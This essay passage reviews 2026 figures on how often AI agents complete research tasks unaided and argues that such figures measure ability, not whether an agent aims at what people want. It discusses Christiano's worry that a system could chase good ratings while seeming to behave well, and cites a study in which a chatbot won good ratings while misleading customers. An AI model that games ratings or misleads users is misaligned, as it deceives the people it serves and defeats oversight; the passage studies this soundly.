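OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how well agents handle the company's own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

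Longer tasks are still harder, but length now matters less. The success rate for the longer tasks was 57% of the rate for the shorter ones in March and 76% by October. This ratio resembles the η that Myers and colleagues measured, because one group of tasks is twice as long as the other, but the groups may also contain different kinds of work.

The kind of work made a larger difference. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users. If success fell by the October ratio with each doubling of task length, a task would have to become about 18 times as long to produce the same drop. Length may still explain some of the gap if writing this code tends to take longer than monitoring.

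Whether people can check the work doesn't fully explain this gap. A developer can run serving code and measure its speed, yet agents usually failed to write it without help. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes these coding tasks as complex, and a task's difficulty can matter even when the result is easy to test.

In the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group had required at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. An agent that succeeds after a human corrects it hasn't shown that it can manage the whole task by itself.

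In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compared these internal figures with estimates of METR's time horizon based on models' scores on Epoch's index. For tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to how messy real work is. METR says its tasks are "much 'cleaner'" than most paid work, so its horizons shouldn't be read as the length of an ordinary job that an agent could take over.

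### Measuring what agents aim at

All these figures measure ability, mostly on tasks with checkable results, and not whether an agent is faithful to what a person wants over the long run. An assistant could manage six months of revision without a mistake and still be aiming for a good rating rather than for what the person wants.

The weaker results on judgement tasks show that skill at checkable work has not fully carried over to work that is harder to check. They don't clearly support Christiano, because his concern is about aims and applies most strongly to a system that could do what people want but does something else. A model that can't design a useful evaluation may be trying to do exactly what METR's staff asked.

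The 2026 studies that come closer to measuring fidelity are short or include few people. For example, Gebreegziabher and colleagues' trial of second ratings lasted two weeks.

A more direct test would compare two assistants that differ only in their training feedback. A developer could train one on students' ratings after a week and the other on ratings after the exam. A year later, students would judge how well the assistant they had used had served them. If both assistants did equally well, this would be good evidence that training on short-run ratings can generalise to judgments made a year later. It would not show whether both assistants had learned to please students.

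A developer could investigate this by withholding an available check from raters. For example, students might rate an assistant without knowing whether its claims about the exam were true, and the developer could verify the claims afterwards. Liang and colleagues used a similar design in their shopping experiments and found a chatbot that earned good immediate ratings while misleading its customers.

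When nobody can assess a result even afterwards, developers have no check to withhold from training. Christiano argues that in such cases they can't find out which training methods generalise well, because a system that aimed at good ratings would also appear to behave well over long periods.
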